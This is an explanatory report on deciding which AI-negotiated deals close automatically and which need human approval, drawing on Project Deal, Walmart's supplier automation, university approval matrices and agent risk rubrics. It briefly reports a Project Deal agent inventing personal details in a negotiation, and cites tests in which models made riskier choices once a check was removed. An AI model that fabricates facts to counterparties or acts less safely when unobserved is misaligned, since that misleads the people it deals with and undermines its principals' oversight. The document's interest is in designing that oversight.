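# Sorting AI-negotiated deals by stakes and reversibility: which close automatically and which need human approval

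## AI agents that make deals, and what human approval of a deal means

A negotiating agent is an AI system that bargains over the terms of a deal for a person or organisation, called its principal, and may be able to commit the principal to the deal. The other side, called the counterparty, may be a person answering messages or may also use an agent. Agents already haggle over second-hand goods for individuals and settle payment terms with suppliers for large companies, and they can finish deals faster than anyone can read them. A principal therefore has to decide which deals a person should approve before they become binding. One way is to sort deals by how much harm a bad deal could do and whether it could be undone, so that routine deals close automatically and the rest wait for human approval.

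### How an agent negotiates

The principal first tells the agent what to buy or sell, what price to aim for, which limits to respect and which concessions it may trade for which gains. In a company, these instructions can be detailed. Pactum, a vendor of negotiation software, reports in *Can AI Really Negotiate?* (2026) that its clients set price thresholds, ranges for contract terms and policies for each category of goods before the agent contacts any supplier.

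The agents then exchange offers and counteroffers. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a seller's agent asked about $75 for a ten-year-old folding bicycle. The buyer's agent pointed out that the tires and latch needed work and offered $55. The seller's agent countered at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. Acceptance is the most important step here because it ordinarily turns a set of terms into a commitment. Performance comes afterwards, when the seller hands over the bicycle and the buyer pays.

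### Project Deal: a market with no sign-off

Anthropic's experiment tested one extreme, no human approval at all, with real people and real goods. The company recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget, which it paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. For a week the agents posted listings, made offers and closed sales on Slack, a workplace chat service. They wrote in ordinary language and had no fixed bargaining protocol. They did not consult the employees during the bidding or seek their approval before closing a deal.

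The market ran in four parallel copies. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the four markets counted, an all-Opus one, and participants learned which it was after answering a survey. In that market the agents struck 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to swap the goods. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But in a footnote about the lack of human sign-off, Anthropic said the arrangement "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world".

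One participant found at the exchange that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic's staff were rather impressed by how well the agent had guessed his taste. Still, he would presumably have refused the purchase at once if asked, because he knew he already had that snowboard, which a short interview had not brought out.

Poor prices were harder to notice. Anthropic estimates that, for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are not trivial, since the median price across the four markets was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices people got once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

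Yet participants gave deals by Opus agents an average fairness score of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. The two ends of the scale represent unfairness to opposite parties, so opposite scores could cancel out in the average, and only 52 people finished the survey. But separate satisfaction ratings showed no significant difference either, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A principal who reviews a finished deal may well catch an unwanted purchase but miss a bad price, unless somebody also supplies a price for comparison.

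The participants were volunteers and colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. It expects more trouble in commerce, including prompt injection, in which a counterparty hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Even among colleagues, one agent invented details about moving into a new home while arranging a day out with somebody's dog. The invented details did no harm there, but they could in a sales contract.

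### Supplier negotiation at Walmart

Large companies were using narrower tools several years earlier. About a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because hiring enough buyers to negotiate would have cost more than it gained. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), whose co-author Michael DeWitt led the project at Walmart, describes a three-month pilot of Pactum's software that began in Canada in January 2021. It involved 89 suppliers of goods and services that Walmart uses but does not resell, such as store carts and fleet services. The chatbot asked for later payment or a discount for early payment, and could offer a longer notice period before Walmart ended a contract. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average. Walmart had needed 20% to agree for the pilot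 to pay off.

Before Walmart's chatbot sent a message, buyers picked the suppliers and helped write the scenarios, the managers who held the budgets helped shape them, and lawyers made sure that the script and the resulting contract met Walmart's standards. After that, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, "the buyer steps out of the process". The article describes these tools as deterministic, meaning that they cannot produce surprise results. The free-form bargaining in Project Deal could produce such results.

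Walmart has since widened the scope. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) cites it as an example of full autonomy, in which its system negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, within limits set by people. Procurement Magazine (July 2026) reported that Pactum's agents discuss payment terms and price discounts with Walmart's suppliers. Much of the evidence on the current scale comes from Pactum, the vendor. For instance, Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) relies on Pactum's website for the statement that the agents have extended payment terms across thousands of suppliers.

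In these accounts, Walmart's staff still approve the suppliers, the acceptable trade-offs and the form of the contract. Pactum adds that anything outside a client's limits goes to a buyer. None of the accounts gives a sum above which a Walmart buyer must sign an individual deal. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, also uses a system that bargains with suppliers, and the system has got better prices over repeated rounds. But Revilla and Saenz report that a human expert at Maersk approves the final agreement.

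### Two senses of ratification

To ratify a deal is to formally approve terms that representatives have already negotiated. For example, when union officials reach a provisional settlement with an employer, it isn't binding until the members vote to accept it. Here, ratification likewise means the human approval that makes a negotiated deal binding.

Lawyers often use "ratification" more narrowly. In the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, it means the principal's later approval of an act that the agent did without authority. If a purchasing clerk who may spend up to $5,000 signs an order for $8,000, the firm can ordinarily disown the order, or ratify it if it likes the terms.

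The two senses differ in what the counterparty has reason to believe. The employer knows that the union's members have yet to vote, but the clerk's supplier may think the order is already final, and the law sometimes protects that belief. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* that under European law an AI agent has no legal personality, and its acceptance generally binds the user only within the authority the user has given. The exception is apparent authority, which broadly covers cases where the counterparty could reasonably think the agent had the power to agree. A firm that wants a real chance to refuse therefore has to stop its agent from accepting too early or make the agent's limits visible. Rida describes one possible tool, a digital attestation in the European identity wallet stating that an agent may buy up to, say, €100 for a named person.

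A deal closes automatically when it becomes binding without any person approving that particular deal. Somebody still approved the whole class of such deals in advance by writing the standing rule, the general instruction under which they close. Walmart's lawyers did much the same when they cleared a script and a contract form.

### Approving everything, approving nothing, and the tiers between

A principal could insist on ratifying every deal, which would protect against the duplicate snowboard, and most organisations would probably choose this if review took no time. But the Walmart chatbot can run 2,000 negotiations at once, and by 2022 it had closed deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached. At that rate, one batch produces 1,360 agreements. If each took ten minutes to review, an assumed figure, the batch would occupy one person for nearly six working weeks. Suppliers would have to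 wait, and the reviewer would probably become less attentive as requests piled up, a decline known as approval fatigue. The firm would also take on again the staff expense that had kept anyone from negotiating with these suppliers before.

Letting every deal close without approval saves the principal all that time, but any mistakes stand. Some are single errors, such as the snowboard. Others come from the standing rule itself, and these are worse because a badly chosen limit affects every deal the rule lets through. Over many such deals, people may also lose influence over what their agents agree to in their name. How much this matters depends on the deal. A second snowboard is a nuisance, but its owner can sell it, while a second ten-year lease on a warehouse could bankrupt a small firm.

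Few people seem to want human review of all their AI agent's transactions, or of none. In a consumer survey reported by Talk Business & Politics, 67% of respondents said they would require review only above a certain amount.

A tiered scheme makes that preference more specific by sorting deals into tiers, with the same kind of approval for every deal in a tier. A threshold is the value or condition at which a deal moves from one tier to the next. A deal's tier depends on its stakes and its reversibility. Stakes are the largest plausible loss, including effects that the price does not show. Reversibility is how much of the earlier position the principal could restore, at what cost, by when, and whether the counterparty would have to agree. The scheme has to consider both properties. For example, a deal that gives a customer list to a competitor may be priced at only $200, but a refund would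 not get the list back.

In outline, the scheme has three tiers:

| Tier | Who approves the particular deal | An invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Nobody; the standing rule covers it | Reordering packaging from a known supplier, at a price within the agreed range and with a right to cancel |
| One approver | A person with authority for deals of that kind | A one-year contract with a new supplier |
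| Deliberation | Several people, who discuss the deal before they decide | A ten-year exclusive contract, or the sale of a patent |

The middle tier will be familiar to many organisations, which already keep a delegation-of-authority matrix, a table of who may approve which commitments and up to what amount. A single approver can be quick but sees the deal from only one role. The top tier takes far more time per deal, but it gives the principal a better chance that someone reviewing the deal knows something the agent and the first reader both missed, perhaps a clash with another contract or a plan to close the plant that the supplies are for.

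A simpler version has reached ordinary shoppers. In October 2026 Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles for AI assistants that buy from the retailer. Customers can require approval of each transaction or, as The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports, set a spending limit, which sorts purchases into two tiers by price alone. Price is a more reasonable test here because Walmart's return policy still applies when an agent has not acted as the shopper intended, according to Lebanon24's *وولمارت تستعد لعصر التسوّق بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, so shoppers already have a way to reverse a mistaken purchase. A firm that signs supply contracts usually has no such promise from the other side, so it cannot tell from a spending limit alone which of its agent's deals it could get out of.

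## How organisations score the stakes of a deal

Universities, public bodies and companies have long had to decide which employees may commit them to which deals. Many record these rules in a delegation-of-authority matrix, and some have published theirs. These tables start with price, as Walmart's spending limit for shoppers does, then add conditions for contracts that price alone would put in the wrong tier.

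### Inside a delegation-of-authority matrix

In the simplest layout, each row is a type of commitment, such as a purchase or a lease, and each column is a role, from department head up to the board. Each cell gives the largest amount that role may approve for that type of commitment. An employee with a contract to sign finds its row, estimates the amount and reads across to the first role with a high enough limit. The limits can vary widely between roles. In *Office of the President*, the University of Connecticut's list of signatories, academic directors may sign contracts for less than $50,000. The chief financial officer may sign for any amount, although contracts of $1 million or more may need the trustees' approval first.

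UCCS's *Contract Approval Matrix* (2014), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, has the amounts in its rows instead and uses the columns for the steps of approval. Some of its rows, slightly simplified, are:

| Type of contract | Legal review | Who signs | Further approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, $5,000 or less | None | Someone the chancellor has authorised | None |
| Purchase, over $5,000 and up to $50,000 | None | Purchasing agent or director | None |
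| Purchase, over $50,000 and under $150,000 | If the purchasing office asks | Purchasing agent or director | Campus controller or deputy |
| Purchase, over $150,000 | Yes | Purchasing agent or director | Campus controller or deputy |
| Revenue, up to $50,000 a year, under five years, not exclusive | Yes | Vice chancellor of the department concerned | None |
| Revenue, over $50,000 a year, or over five years, or exclusive | Yes | Chancellor or finance vice chancellor | None |
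| Transfer of title to land | Yes | Chancellor | Board of Regents |

For purchases, a higher price mostly adds checks. The same purchasing agent can sign for $6,000 or $600,000, but a lawyer, a vice chancellor and the campus controller must also check the larger order. For contracts that bring in money, price is one of three factors that can move a contract to a higher tier. A $1,000-a-year contract with an exclusivity clause, which typically forbids one party to deal with the other's competitors, goes to the same officers as a $100,000-a-year contract. A transfer of land goes to the Board of Regents, the university's governing body, whatever its price.

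Under the University of Hawaii's *Policy on Contracts and Signing Authority* (2024), a dean may ordinarily sign a contract only if it passes four tests: it affects only the dean's own programs, it costs no more than $25,000 in total, it doesn't affect central systems or other units, and it carries no unusual risk, such as an obligation lasting more than five years. The university's president must be told in advance about "Significant Commitments", which are contracts that meet any one of eight criteria, including the potential for controversy, unusual liability, operations abroad and the formation of a joint venture. Requiring a deal to pass every test, and escalating it if it meets any one criterion, is a good pattern for automatic closing too, because it prevents a low price from offsetting a dangerous clause.

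People can resolve gaps in a matrix as they find them, but a router, the rules or software that assign deals to tiers, needs instructions in advance. The UCCS matrix, for example, has one row for purchases under $150,000 and another for those over $150,000, so neither covers a purchase of exactly $150,000. An employee would presumably ask the purchasing office. For a router, the cautious instruction is to pick the higher tier.

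### Counting the whole commitment

To apply a dollar limit, an organisation must first decide what counts towards a deal's value. The US Postal Service's *Actions Exceeding a Contracting Officer’s Delegated Authority* requires contracting officers to estimate the probable total value of an action, including options and renewals that may extend the contract beyond its first term or quantity.

A deal's tier can depend on how much of the contract is counted. Suppose an agent negotiates a software subscription at $900 a month for three years, with two options to renew for a year each. The first payment is $900, the first three years cost $32,400, and all five years cost $54,000. These three amounts fall in different UCCS purchasing bands, and only the five-year total involves the campus controller.

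The firm may never spend the final $21,600, and the Postal Service's word "probable" leaves room to count less than the maximum. The University of Hawaii counts any renewal or option terms toward its deans' $25,000 limit. This stricter count seems better for deals that close automatically, especially if the contract renews unless somebody cancels it, because a firm with hundreds of such contracts may have nobody watching the renewal dates.

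Whether a sum counts as large also depends on the payer's budget. The University of Hawaii presumes that spending $1 million in a year under one contract is significant, but it would also consider a one-off $900,000 significant for a school with an annual budget of $9 million. It says the example is meant as a guide and "not to be a rigid 10%-of-budget rule".

Price is a poor measure of what it costs to end a contract, so the Postal Service also considers potential liability. USPS's *Reviews and Approvals of Contract Awards, Modifications and Terminations* requires a vice president to approve new contracts of $10 million or more, and to approve ending any contract whose price or potential termination liability exceeds $1 million. Ending a sensitive or highly visible contract requires the same approval, whatever its price. An AI agent that may renegotiate or cancel contracts needs limits for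 those actions too, and a firm's purchasing limits may not be suitable.

### Materiality: when a small sum matters

Accountants face a similar problem when they decide whether an error in a company's accounts is material, meaning important enough to affect the judgment of people who rely on the accounts. A common rule of thumb treats an error of less than 5% as immaterial. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission staff's view of this rule. In its example, errors add up to a 4% overstatement of net income, and management and the auditor let them stand because no single item is off by more than 5%.

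The staff rejected that conclusion. They did not object to 5% as a first step, but found no basis in law or the accounting literature for relying on a percentage alone. Their test is whether a reasonable person would be quite likely to find the error important, which depends on the circumstances as well as the size. A small error may hide a change in the trend of earnings or turn a loss into a profit. It may also conceal an unlawful transaction, help managers qualify for bonuses, or affect whether the company has complied with regulations or loan terms.

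An error that is a small percentage of profit can still matter, as in the loan case. Suppose a bank may demand early repayment if a company's annual profit falls below $10 million. The company reports $10.1 million but has overstated its profit by $150,000. The error is about 1.5% of reported profit, well under the rule of thumb, but the true profit is $9.95 million, so the bank could demand repayment.

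The bulletin isn't a Commission rule, and the SEC staff who wrote it for financial statements warned that other factors may apply elsewhere. According to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024), experts thought it had lasted well in its own field 25 years after its publication. Its test also carries over fairly naturally to deals. A term is material if a reasonable manager who learned of it might have refused the deal or asked for something in return.

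Part of the accounting argument seems to count against automating this judgment. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, whose work the SEC staff quote at length, declined to issue a general formula because the predominant view was that only people who have all the facts can judge materiality properly. A router will rarely have all the facts, but its task is easier than an auditor's because it can respond to any warning sign by referring the deal to a person for the final judgment. A false alarm takes up some of the reviewer's limited time, but this is usually less harmful than missing a clause.

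### Stakes that the price misses

What should a router look for? The published rules point to several kinds of term that can make a cheap deal dangerous.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and an uncapped one has no upper limit. A firm that hires a hall for $3,000 and promises to pay for any damage could have to pay for the whole building if its event starts a fire. This is presumably why the University of Hawaii does not let deans sign contracts that require more insurance than the university normally carries. Exclusivity instead prevents the firm from making better deals with others. The contract contains no figure for that loss, and the firm may not know how large it is until a better offer arrives.

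Data rights can also have a tiny price, as with the $200 sale of a customer list to a competitor. Trinity University requires its chief information officer to sign every contract for technology or data sharing, while it generally sends contracts to the president or a vice president only above $100,000. The officer signs because they have expertise that a senior manager with a bigger spending limit may lack.

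The precedent a deal sets is harder to find in the text of a single contract. If an agent agrees to pay one supplier faster, the cost of $200 a year looks trivial, but giving the same terms to 1,000 other suppliers who hear of it would add $200,000 a year. Any departure from the firm's standard terms is a practical warning sign. The University of Hawaii already uses this sign. Its lawyers review substantive changes to approved templates, but do not need to review a template that a department uses unchanged for its proper purpose.

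Finally, a deal may harm people who took no part in it. The two sides have little reason to include that harm in the price, and an agent told to get a good price has no reason to mention the harm. The University of Hawaii requires senior approval for any agreement that involves children on campus, regardless of the agreement's value. A firm might do the same for contracts that affect the safety of its customers or neighbours.

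### Rubrics for AI agents

A matrix is written on the assumption that a person will sign the deal. Recent rubrics for AI agents drop that assumption and, besides the value at risk, cover the agent's autonomy (how much it can do before anyone checks) and its reach (how many people and systems its actions can affect).

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank estimates its expected loss by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan it would lose and the amount outstanding. The adapted version for an agent is

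expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × how far it spreads.

In this formula, an error that affects 50 contracts counts 50 times as much as an error that affects one. This weighting suits an agent that closes many deals under one standing rule.

In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a materiality score for agents in financial institutions. The score combines an agent's impact (1 to 10), its autonomy (1 to 5) and the severity of the tools it can use. They cap how much tools can add to the score, and prove that the number of tools alone can never lift an agent into a higher tier. Without the cap, an agent with a dozen harmless search tools might outrank one that can only send payments. Impact and autonomy partly overlap, however. Their example of the highest impact is an agent that can write directly to a trading system without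 human confirmation, so the lack of a human check counts towards both.

These scores describe the agent as a whole, but a purchasing manager needs something more specific, because the same agent may order packaging and negotiate an exclusive licence. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) comes closer by scoring each action between 0 and 1 on several dimensions. It weights the dimensions by importance and converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100. In its sample bands, an action scoring below 30 gets automatic approval and one above 60 goes to a person.

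An average can hide a single high-risk clause. Suppose a contract scores 0.1 on four dimensions and 1.0 on a fifth, exclusivity, all equally weighted. Its average is 0.28, or 28 out of 100, so it would close automatically under Satta Chiris and Mishra's three bands alone. They therefore include an optional score for how unevenly the risk is spread, and recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the risk is uneven. This contract scores 72 out of 100 for unevenness.

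*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) avoids the problem by classifying each agent by its worst score. It rates agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reach, data sensitivity and reversibility, and a single 3 puts an agent in the top tier. This resembles the University of Hawaii's rule for Significant Commitments. The drawback is that the top tier fills up quickly, with four of the paper's seven typical agents in it and none in the lowest tier. If a firm's deals were distributed the same way, none would close automatically, so a rule of this kind needs a short list of serious triggers.

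Scoring autonomy also makes the process circular when a firm uses the score to decide who reviews a deal. Human review lowers the autonomy score, which could lower the total enough to remove the review. Removing the review then raises the autonomy score again. The simplest fix is to score every deal as if nobody will review it before it closes.

One study gives a reason to keep the scoring separate from the agent negotiating the deal, though it did not test supply negotiations directly. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from AURA, tested 20 models on 1,249 situations in which an agent had to choose its next step. It changed one feature of a situation at a time, such as the number of people affected or the presence of a check before the action took effect. When that check was removed, 52.3% of the cases that models had handled safely became unsafe. Some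 models may have acted just as before, but in a setting where nobody could now catch the mistake.

### A free contract against a $50,000 order

In a hypothetical example, a furniture maker's agent has two deals ready. One is a $50,000 order of standard hinges, at the usual price, from a supplier the firm has used for years. In the other, a start-up will provide free delivery-scheduling software if the firm uses no other scheduling service for three years.

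On stakes alone, the free contract deserves review before the hinges, because the firm could lose more on it. The firm could plausibly lose about $50,000 at most on the hinges, if it pays and gets nothing usable. The free contract's exclusivity clause could cost it $120,000 if a rival scheduling service would save the firm $40,000 a year. Sorting by price would close the free contract automatically, while the hinges may wait for approval.

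Even under a careful matrix, a deal with an exclusivity clause might not get legal review. At UCCS, the purchasing agent could sign the order for hinges without a lawyer. For the free software, the choice of row matters more than any number in the table. The condition about exclusivity appears only in the rows for revenue contracts, so if someone filed the software as a purchase, it would fall in the lowest band, where the department needs no legal review. If they filed it under agreements "not involving commitment of funds", the chancellor or the provost would have to sign it, and a lawyer would have to review it unless it followed an approved template.

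Other universities have rules that cover contracts even when little or no money is involved. Idaho State University's *Contract Approval and Execution* requires an authorised signatory even for "zero-dollar" contracts, which create obligations without any payment. The University of Louisville's *University Contract Review and Approval and Signature Authority* (2024) generally requires legal review whatever the amount, and it covers online terms that people accept with a click. Free software often comes with such terms, and an agent could accept them in seconds.

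The furniture maker could set two rules instead of having lawyers read everything. Any restriction on whom it may deal with would go to a person. Orders for standard goods from a known supplier at the usual price would close automatically, up to a limit it sets.

### How much precision a score can bear

A sceptic may object that scoring turns guesses into numbers that people then treat as facts. The furniture maker's case partly supports this objection. The expected loss from exclusivity is $24,000 if the chance of wanting the rival service is one in five, but only $600 if it is one in 200. If the hinges have a 2% chance of total loss, their expected loss is $1,000, so which deal scores higher depends on a probability that nobody at the firm knows.

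The rubrics have the same weakness. Nagaraj and Lee call their numerical parameters illustrative and leave calibration as an open problem. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, the weights for different fields of work reflect economic and claims-handling priorities and are not a universal risk score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, and one of their own examples shows how easily this happens. They give a typical transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, a 1 for its authority to act, although their rubric defines 1 as read-only or advisory and 3 as full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move the agent from the middle tier to the top one.

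The problem remains when a language model does the scoring. Satta Chiris and Mishra, whose framework uses one for much of its scoring, warn that such models can give different answers to statements that mean the same thing.

Dollar thresholds are somewhat arbitrary too, but two clerks who count the same contract by the same method should reach the same figure. A firm can get some of that consistency for the other stakes by asking questions whose answers can be checked. Does the contract limit whom we may buy from? Is our liability capped, and at what amount? Does anyone outside the firm receive our customers' data? These questions are cruder than a score of 0.55, and they can still miss things. For example, a promise to buy 95% of the firm's hinges from one supplier is nearly exclusive, even if the contract never uses the word "exclusive".

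The firm can find some of these gaps before it relies on the questions by having two people separately sort the same sample of past contracts, then looking at every contract they put in different tiers. Rewriting vague questions will resolve some disagreements. If two careful readers still disagree about a kind of contract, the firm has no good basis for letting its agent close such contracts automatically.

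## Judging whether a deal can be undone

Once a firm knows how much it could lose on a bad deal, it needs to know how much of that loss would remain after it tried to get out. That amount can differ greatly between two deals with the same stakes. A firm can usually return or resell plain cardboard boxes, for example, but boxes printed with its logo are nearly worthless to anyone else.

It is more useful to judge how far a deal can be undone than to call it simply reversible or irreversible. As Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which covers the actions of AI agents in general, uses four classes: exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. Most cancelled deals probably belong in the middle two, because the firm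 gets its money back, less some costs, but can't recover the lost time.

For a particular deal, the firm needs to answer four questions:

- What share of the loss could it recover?
- What would it cost to get out?
- By when would it have to act?
- Would the counterparty have to agree?

### Unrecovered loss

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer's AI agent negotiates 1,000 supply deals a week. In one deal, it buys $50,000 of electric motors that turn out not to fit the firm's machines. The contract allows returns within 30 days for a 90% refund, and sending the motors back costs $1,000. The firm loses $6,000 if somebody notices the problem in time to return the motors, and the full $50,000 if nobody does.

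The unrecovered loss, U, is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is:

U = q[V(1 − r) + k] + (1 − q)V = V(1 − qr) + qk

Here V is the value at risk, r is the share of it the firm can recover, k is the cost of getting out of the deal, and q is the chance that someone notices the defect in time. With V = $50,000, r = 0.9 and k = $1,000, the expected loss is $6,000 if q is 1 and $28,000 if q is 0.5.

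The contract is the same in both cases, so the extra $22,000 comes entirely from people failing to notice. Better refund terms may not make up for this. If the supplier refunded only half the price but somebody always noticed in time, the unrecovered loss would be $26,000, still less than with a 90% refund that the firm claims half the time.

The formula applies only if the firm would recover more than it spends on getting out (rV is greater than k). Otherwise it should keep the bad deal, and U equals V. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can revise their work, classes an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. Under this formula, the cost is prohibitive once k reaches rV. U is also an average. At q = 0.5, U for the motors is $28,000, but the firm would actually lose either $6,000 or $50,000. A firm that could not survive the larger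 loss should give more weight to V.

Whether an exit requires consent matters because a counterparty that has to agree can charge for agreeing. Returning the motors saves the firm $44,000, so without a right of return the supplier might demand, say, $30,000 to take them back. The exit cost would then be $31,000, and the unrecovered loss would be $36,000 even if somebody always noticed. A router should therefore treat a deal as irreversible if the only way out requires the other side's consent.

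### Who would notice

A right to cancel protects a firm only if someone checks the purchase in time, and automatic closing removes the person who would check. A buyer who approved the motors would know what the firm had ordered and might remember the 30-day limit. If the deal closed automatically, the motors could sit in a warehouse until the next production run, and the firm might not open a crate until day 45, too late to cancel.

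The chance of noticing a bad deal also depends on what is wrong with it. In Project Deal, the duplicate snowboard was obvious at the exchange, but the worse prices were not. A firm will probably notice goods of the wrong size when someone tries to use them. It may never notice an inflated price, and it may not notice an exclusivity clause until a better supplier appears.

Records of past mistakes will overstate q, because they leave out the defects that nobody caught. A random sample gives a fairer estimate. Suppose a buyer at the illustrative firm rereads 200 randomly chosen deals that closed automatically and finds serious defects in ten. If other staff had reported only five of those before the deadline to cancel, q is about 0.5. Ten defects are too few to estimate q precisely, but enough to show that the firm should not assume q is 1.

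Noticing a problem after a deal closes doesn't help if nothing can be recovered. Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that, for AI agents, detection and reversal cannot work against irreversible harm and only prevention can. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, but human approval can intercept a deal if the deal waits for it. The result is therefore a reason not to rely on checks after closing, but it doesn't weaken the case for approval beforehand.

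### The value of waiting

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a related question, how much it is worth to keep a choice open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that could be developed now, irreversibly, or left alone while more information arrived about the consequences. Ignoring the information still to come makes immediate development look better than it is. They called the correction for this quasi-option value.

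The same reasoning applies to a contract. Suppose a supplier offers the illustrative firm a three-year exclusive deal. There is a 60% chance that the deal will save the firm $100,000, and a 40% chance that a cheaper kind of motor will appear and the deal will cost the firm $80,000. Signing today is worth $28,000 on average. If the firm waits three months, it will know whether the deal will save money, but will lose $10,000 of the savings. It would then sign only if the deal would save money, so waiting is worth 60% of $90,000, or $54,000 on average.

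Waiting three months without learning anything would be worth only $22,000, because the firm would still risk the $80,000 loss. Waiting with the information is worth $32,000 more than that, and this difference is the quasi-option value. Waiting with the information is worth only $26,000 more than signing today. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* largely to clear up a confusion between these two quantities. The information can have value even when waiting is a mistake, and Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should always avoid irreversible actions. If the chance of a cheaper motor were only 5%, the information would be worth $4,000, but signing today would beat waiting by $5,500.

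Delay is useful only if it also brings new information. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists this as a condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, adds that delay can mean missing an opportunity. Leaving a contract in a manager's inbox for three days doesn't help if the manager learns nothing new about it, and the supplier may sell to someone else in the meantime, which would make refusing to sign irreversible too.

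Sometimes the firm can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company may have to drill an exploratory well to find out whether there is enough to sell. Similarly, a firm may not find out whether a new supplier delivers on time until it places an order, which is a reason to place a small one.

For most supply contracts, however, a firm would probably gain more from estimating the stakes better than from calculating the value of waiting. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which Bulte and colleagues found that this value, known as quasi-option value, mattered considerably less to the decision than getting the ordinary valuations right. The OECD adds that there is too little evidence to say whether this holds generally.

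### One-way and two-way doors

Jeff Bezos offered managers a simpler rule in his 2015 letter to Amazon's shareholders. He called decisions that are difficult or impossible to reverse one-way doors, and said people should make them slowly, after wide consultation. He said most decisions are two-way doors, which can be reversed, so one person with good judgment or a small group can make them quickly. He complained that large organisations tend to use the slow process for both, which makes them sluggish and too wary of experiments.

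This complaint is a good argument for letting some deals close automatically, but it does not show that too much caution is the more dangerous mistake. Bezos acknowledged in a footnote that his view undoubtedly reflected some survivorship bias. Companies that habitually make irreversible decisions quickly, he wrote, die out before they get large, so an observer of large companies will mostly see too much caution.

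The door comparison also assumes that whoever makes a decision will check the result and reverse the decision if they dislike it. Bezos stated this condition in Amazon's letter the next year, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, where he wrote that being wrong may cost less than people think if they are good at recognising and correcting bad decisions quickly. Being good at this corresponds to a high q in the formula. When a deal closes automatically, no person has made the decision, so the firm has to arrange for someone to check the result.

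The door metaphor fits contracts badly in other ways. Andy Jassy, Bezos's successor at Amazon, later described a two-way door as one where going back has few or no consequences, but returning the motors costs $6,000 even when everything goes well. The motors can also be returned for only 30 days, so the contract becomes a one-way door after the first month.

### How Magentic-UI sorts an agent's actions

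Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) used reversibility to decide which actions need approval in *Magentic-UI*, a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, write code and handle files. The developer labels each type of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The user must approve or refuse an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while one that never is, such as scrolling down a page, goes ahead automatically. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model looks at the particular click and decides whether a person needs to approve it.

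The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for about an hour each, on tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought adding items to a shopping cart was too low-risk to need approval, but participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Four also asked for a third option beyond yes and no. In a negotiation, an obvious one would be to send the agent back to change a term.

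Labels on types of action are less useful for deals. An agent may accept a cancellable order and a ten-year lease with the same click, so nearly every acceptance would fall into the "maybe" class, and the model would have to read the contract to tell them apart. It would also need to consider the stakes, since a pizza is hard to return but rarely important enough to need human approval. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe approval systems that classify actions by both reversibility and impact. They warn that coarse classes block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier hard to maintain.

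Figures for AI agents in general may make negotiation look safer than it is, because negotiating agents routinely send messages to outsiders. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, most of the actions were low-risk and reversible, and only a tiny fraction had irreversible consequences, such as sending messages to outsiders.

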